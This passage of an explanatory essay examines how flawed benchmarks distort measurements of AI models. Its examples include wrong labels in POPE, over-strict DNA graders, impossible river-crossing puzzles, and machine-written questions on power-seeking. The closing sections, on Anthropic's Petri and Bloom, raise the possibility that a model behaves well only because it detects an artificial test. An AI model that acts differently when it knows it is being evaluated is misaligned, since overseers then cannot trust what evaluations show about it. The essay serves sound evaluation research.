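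None of the reports gave an example question from a test, even though one harmless or partly redacted example can show whether a question requires recall, reasoning or planning. None fully described how the developers tried to get the model's best performance. Comparisons with human scores can also mislead. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's chart, they noted that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, with several correct answers, while Gemini had to choose only one.

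STREAM's summary checklist has an item for results under alternative testing conditions, which could include showing a model only the answer options, but it has no separate item for that check. A separate item would be particularly useful for private tests. Anyone can run the check on WMDP, but only Anthropic can run it on the 33 private questions about biological weapons that it used for Claude Opus 4. A company could publish the model's accuracy when shown only the answer options, along with the score from always choosing the longest option, without revealing any of the questions.

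## Can generated tests make a model look weaker or safer than it is?

Shortcuts raise scores, but other faults in generated tests lower them. The program that generates a test can copy a wrong label into the answer key, accept only one of several correct answers, or produce a puzzle that has no solution. These faults matter most when a company uses a test to rule out a danger. A low score on a biology quiz, which Ho and Berg consider a good sign, is one only if a capable model could have scored higher.

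Suppose a company adds safeguards only if a model completes at least 60% of a set of DNA design tasks. A model completes 75%, but the grading program rejects a quarter of its correct designs. The model scores 56%, and the company releases it without safeguards. In general, if a share *u* of the tasks is impossible and the program rejects a share *v* of the correct answers to the others, a model that can solve a share *a* of the possible tasks scores

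*S* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*)*a*.

If 30% of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect model can't score above 70%, so a warning set to trigger at 80% would never go off. Correcting for guessing doesn't help, because it can only lower the score further.

### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE is a test of object hallucination, the tendency of a model to report objects that aren't in a picture. A program builds it from 500 COCO photos in which people had labelled 80 kinds of object. Each photo gets six questions of the form "Is there a ___ in the image?", three about labelled objects, where the answer is "yes", and three about unlabelled ones, where the answer is "no". The program picks the unlabelled objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photo. The answer key is correct only if the labels are accurate and complete.

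*Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) found a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) did a fuller check by having two people relabel all 500 photos and agree on each answer. The table shows the results as percentages of the questions.

| Answer in POPE | Correct | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
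| Yes | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| No | 94.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

Wrong "yes" answers often came from lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. Wrong "no" answers came from things that are hard to spot, such as people behind glass or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. The unclear cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

A model that saw everything perfectly would therefore lose points. If it agreed with the key on half of the unclear questions, it would score about 84% on the "yes" questions and 96% on the "no" questions, or 90% overall. Ovis2-8B, one of the best models in the comparison, scored 90.5%, so a better model could hardly score higher on POPE.

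Wrong keys cost the best models the most. If a share *e* of the answers to yes/no questions is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, a model with true accuracy *a* scores

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 10% of the answers in a two-choice test's answer key are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and random guessing still scores 50%.

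Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers and dropped the unclear questions. They compared 17 models by F1, POPE's main measure. F1 combines the share of present objects a model reports with the share of its reports that are correct. Scores rose for 16 of the 17 models, although part of the rise must come from dropping the unclear questions. The ranking also changed, as these four models show.

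| Model | F1 on POPE | Rank | F1 after correction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8 | 11 | 88.2 | 17 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 |

POPE's wrong labels favoured models that readily answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 93.5% of the questions labelled "yes", although the object was clearly visible in only 76.9% of them. It must therefore have answered "yes" to at least 72% of the rest, where the object was absent or doubtful, and POPE counted those answers as correct.

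So the same labels made careful models look worse at recognising objects and hid some of the hallucinations the test was supposed to catch. In the version with randomly chosen absent objects, the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models after the correction. For Ovis2-4B, it rose from 24 to 49.

### When more than one answer is right

An answer key can also omit correct answers. DNA encodes each building block of a protein as a three-letter code, and leucine, serine and arginine have six codes each. The protein fragment leucine-serine-arginine therefore has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 correct DNA sequences. A grader that accepted only one reference sequence would reject the other 215.

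SeqQA2, the template-based part of LABBench2, contains many design tasks of this kind, so Laurent and colleagues grade them with checking programs. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (DeepAutonomy Team, 2026) argues that these programs can still be too strict, because they include assumptions that the question doesn't state.

The DeepAutonomy Team built an AI agent for biological data analysis and tested it on SeqQA2's 400 questions. They then reviewed 91 cases by hand, most of them design tasks. Where a task allowed several designs, they accepted any answer that met the stated biological requirements. They judged 63 of the 91 correct. They accepted 18 of 19 DNA sequences rewritten to suit a particular organism and 14 of 19 primer designs, but only one of seven designs for Gibson assembly, a method of joining pieces of DNA.

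The review is good evidence that some SeqQA2 questions have several valid answers, but weak evidence that the official scores are too low. The reviewers were judging their own agent, so they had an interest in accepting its answers. The agent also scored lower under the revised grading than in the report's main results with all four language models it ran on (71.25% versus 75.00% with GPT-5.5, for example). Accepting more answers should have raised the scores, so something else must have changed too.

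Tests not built from templates can also have faulty answer keys. The same team audited BixBench, a set of 205 questions based on real scientific analyses. A file that should list the zebra finch's chromosome lengths is identical to the jackdaw's, and some of the reference results for the finch come from jackdaw data. An agent that found the correct lengths elsewhere could lose the point. Another question asks about the severity of COVID-19, but the reference analysis uses each patient's worst medical event of any kind, including injection-site reactions.

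### River crossings with no solution

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), all at Apple, is the best-known case of a study with impossible test items. It tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that a program can make larger step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

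The program filled the numbers of pairs and seats into a fixed text, and a simulator checked every move in the model's solution. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and eventually reached zero. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that leading models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

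Many readers took this as a serious setback for language models. An essay in Communications of the ACM, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, argued that models that fail at a puzzle first-year AI students routinely solve are unlikely to lead to general intelligence. The essay conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, which weakens its argument.

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the river crossings were impossible. The boat had three seats in every puzzle with more than three pairs, which left no solution for six or more pairs. The simulator could only record a failure on those puzzles, so a model that correctly said one was impossible would have received the same zero as a model that gave a wrong sequence of crossings.

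The number of seats in the boat matters more than the number of pairs. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, so each round trip moves one more pair to the far side. The pairs never separate, so nobody breaks the rule. This takes 2*N* − 3 crossings for *N* pairs, or 197 for 100 pairs. With three seats, only one pair fits, and if that pair rows back, nothing has changed. The solver therefore has to split up the pairs, which is much harder and works only for up to five pairs.

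In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat, where it also wrote the most reasoning. Larger puzzles were therefore not necessarily harder, and a graph of accuracy against the number of pairs could mislead readers about what the model found difficult.

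### Did the main claim survive?

Lawsen also objected to the Tower of Hanoi results. A solution for *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, far more than the models could write out. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. But he ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model may remember. By his corrected estimate, models had room to write out the moves for about 12 disks, but most failed before nine. He suggested that they chose to stop early, and one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

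In a later revision, Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They said the larger crossings were less suitable for testing planning because they need a bigger boat, and that their main findings still held. Models mostly failed at River Crossing with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. On the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which needs 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came after about 40, long before the model ran out of output space. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

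This reply convincingly shows that models also failed on solvable puzzles. The impossible crossings added zeros to the end of the graph, but they didn't cause the fall in scores. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, so a lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

It is less clear that the failures show a general limit on reasoning. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticises the Apple study for overlooking simple explanations. One is that the model makes occasional errors. The simulator rejects a whole solution for one bad move, so a model that gets each move right with probability *p* solves a puzzle of *L* moves with probability *p*ᴸ. If *p* stays at 99%, the model solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine.

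Carelessness doesn't explain all of the evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed before the fiftieth move with 12. If its error rate were constant, its first mistake would come at about the same point in both, on average. The model also solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples. If so, the puzzles partly measured familiarity.

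Later researchers took more care to choose puzzles that can be solved. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), for example, used only the Tower of Hanoi because it has a solution at every size.

Newer models do much better on these puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both remained stable on River Crossing, while the other four, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often failed from the second level on. No model did well on every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at the fourth level, and only GPT-5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 solved even the easiest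 level of Sudoku. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since, so these results probably understate what the best models can do now.

Utsho and colleagues expected a model that truly reasons to get worse gradually, and they read a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the formula *p*ᴸ, which produces a steep drop without any change in how the model works. In describing the river crossings, they don't say which combinations of pairs and seats have a solution, though they give such a condition for a puzzle about filling water jugs. This omission affects only the failures, because any answer that passes the simulator's check shows that the puzzle was solvable.

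### Questions about a model's inclinations

Some safety tests ask what a model would choose to do, so their questions have no correct answer. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write many such questions. A prompt described a worrying disposition, such as seeking more power than a task requires, explained why it could be dangerous, and gave a few examples. The model then wrote a new question with two possible answers. In a separate request, a model identified which answer showed the disposition. Crowdworkers checked samples of the results.

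One of the resulting collections covers 16 risks from advanced AI with about 24,500 questions, roughly a third of them written by people. A typical question asks the model whether it will ever be able to check its own code without human review. The model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the answer that matches the disposition being tested. A high score on questions about power means that the model chose answers that express a desire for more power. The score doesn't measure whether the model could gain power, and the model may act differently from its answers.

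The collection contains human-written and machine-written questions on the same 16 topics, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Researchers who re-examined it in 2024 found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the machine-written ones. An evaluator's judgment of whether the model was safe could therefore have depended on which set they used. This was the largest gap, but the average difference across the 16 topics was still 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. After four runs, the differences were statistically significant for 14 of the 16 topics.

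The human-written and machine-written sets covered different subjects under the same name. On the power-seeking questions, a simple classifier could tell the two sets apart by meaning with 99% accuracy, even though people found this hard. The gap in scores shrank to two or three points only when the researchers had a newer model write new questions and told it to cover the subjects in the human-written set, such as the appeal of power and the supervision of others.

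The choice of subjects can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model accepts 90% of offers to lead a committee and 20% of offers to control other people. If nine-tenths of the questions are about committees and the rest are about controlling people, it scores 83% for power-seeking. If only a tenth are about committees, it scores 27%. Each score is accurate for its own set of questions, but neither measures the model's general inclination to seek power.

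The re-examination gives little reason to trust the human-written questions more than the machine-written ones. A language model graded all the questions for relevance, clarity and correct labelling, and the human-written ones averaged 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the machine-written ones. Both sets contained missing answer options and wrong labels. The difference of 0.9 isn't strong evidence that the machine-written questions are better, because the grader followed the researchers' own criteria and may favour the kind of question language models write. But the results do mean that agreement with the human-written set can't be the standard for judging a new one.

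The researchers therefore also used a check that doesn't need a trusted set. They gave a model the definition of power-seeking and told it to answer first in the most power-seeking way and then in the least. On a good set of questions, the score should fall from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. If it only moves between 30% and 60%, the questions are too vague or too badly labelled to reveal a strong inclination, or they make the model refuse regardless of its preferences. A low score on such a set can't rule out a strong inclination to seek power.

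### Validating newer behavioural tests

More recent tools generate whole situations instead of questions with two answers. Anthropic released two of them, Petri and Bloom, in late 2025. With Petri, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and one model simulates the users and the software tools in a long conversation with the model under test. Another model then scores the transcripts and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. Bloom starts from a description of a single behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and estimates how often the behaviour occurs.

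Anthropic validated Bloom in two ways. Researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the best judging model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs. They also instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, and Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which a manual review found was about as frequent in the ordinary model.

The second check resembles telling a model to give its most power-seeking answers. It shows that the test can detect a behaviour when it is present, which neither POPE's labels nor the impossible river crossings allowed. But a model instructed to behave oddly does so openly. A model that behaves well because it detects that the situation is artificial could still get a low score. Comparing the judge's scores with people's wouldn't reveal this, because the people read the same well-behaved transcripts.
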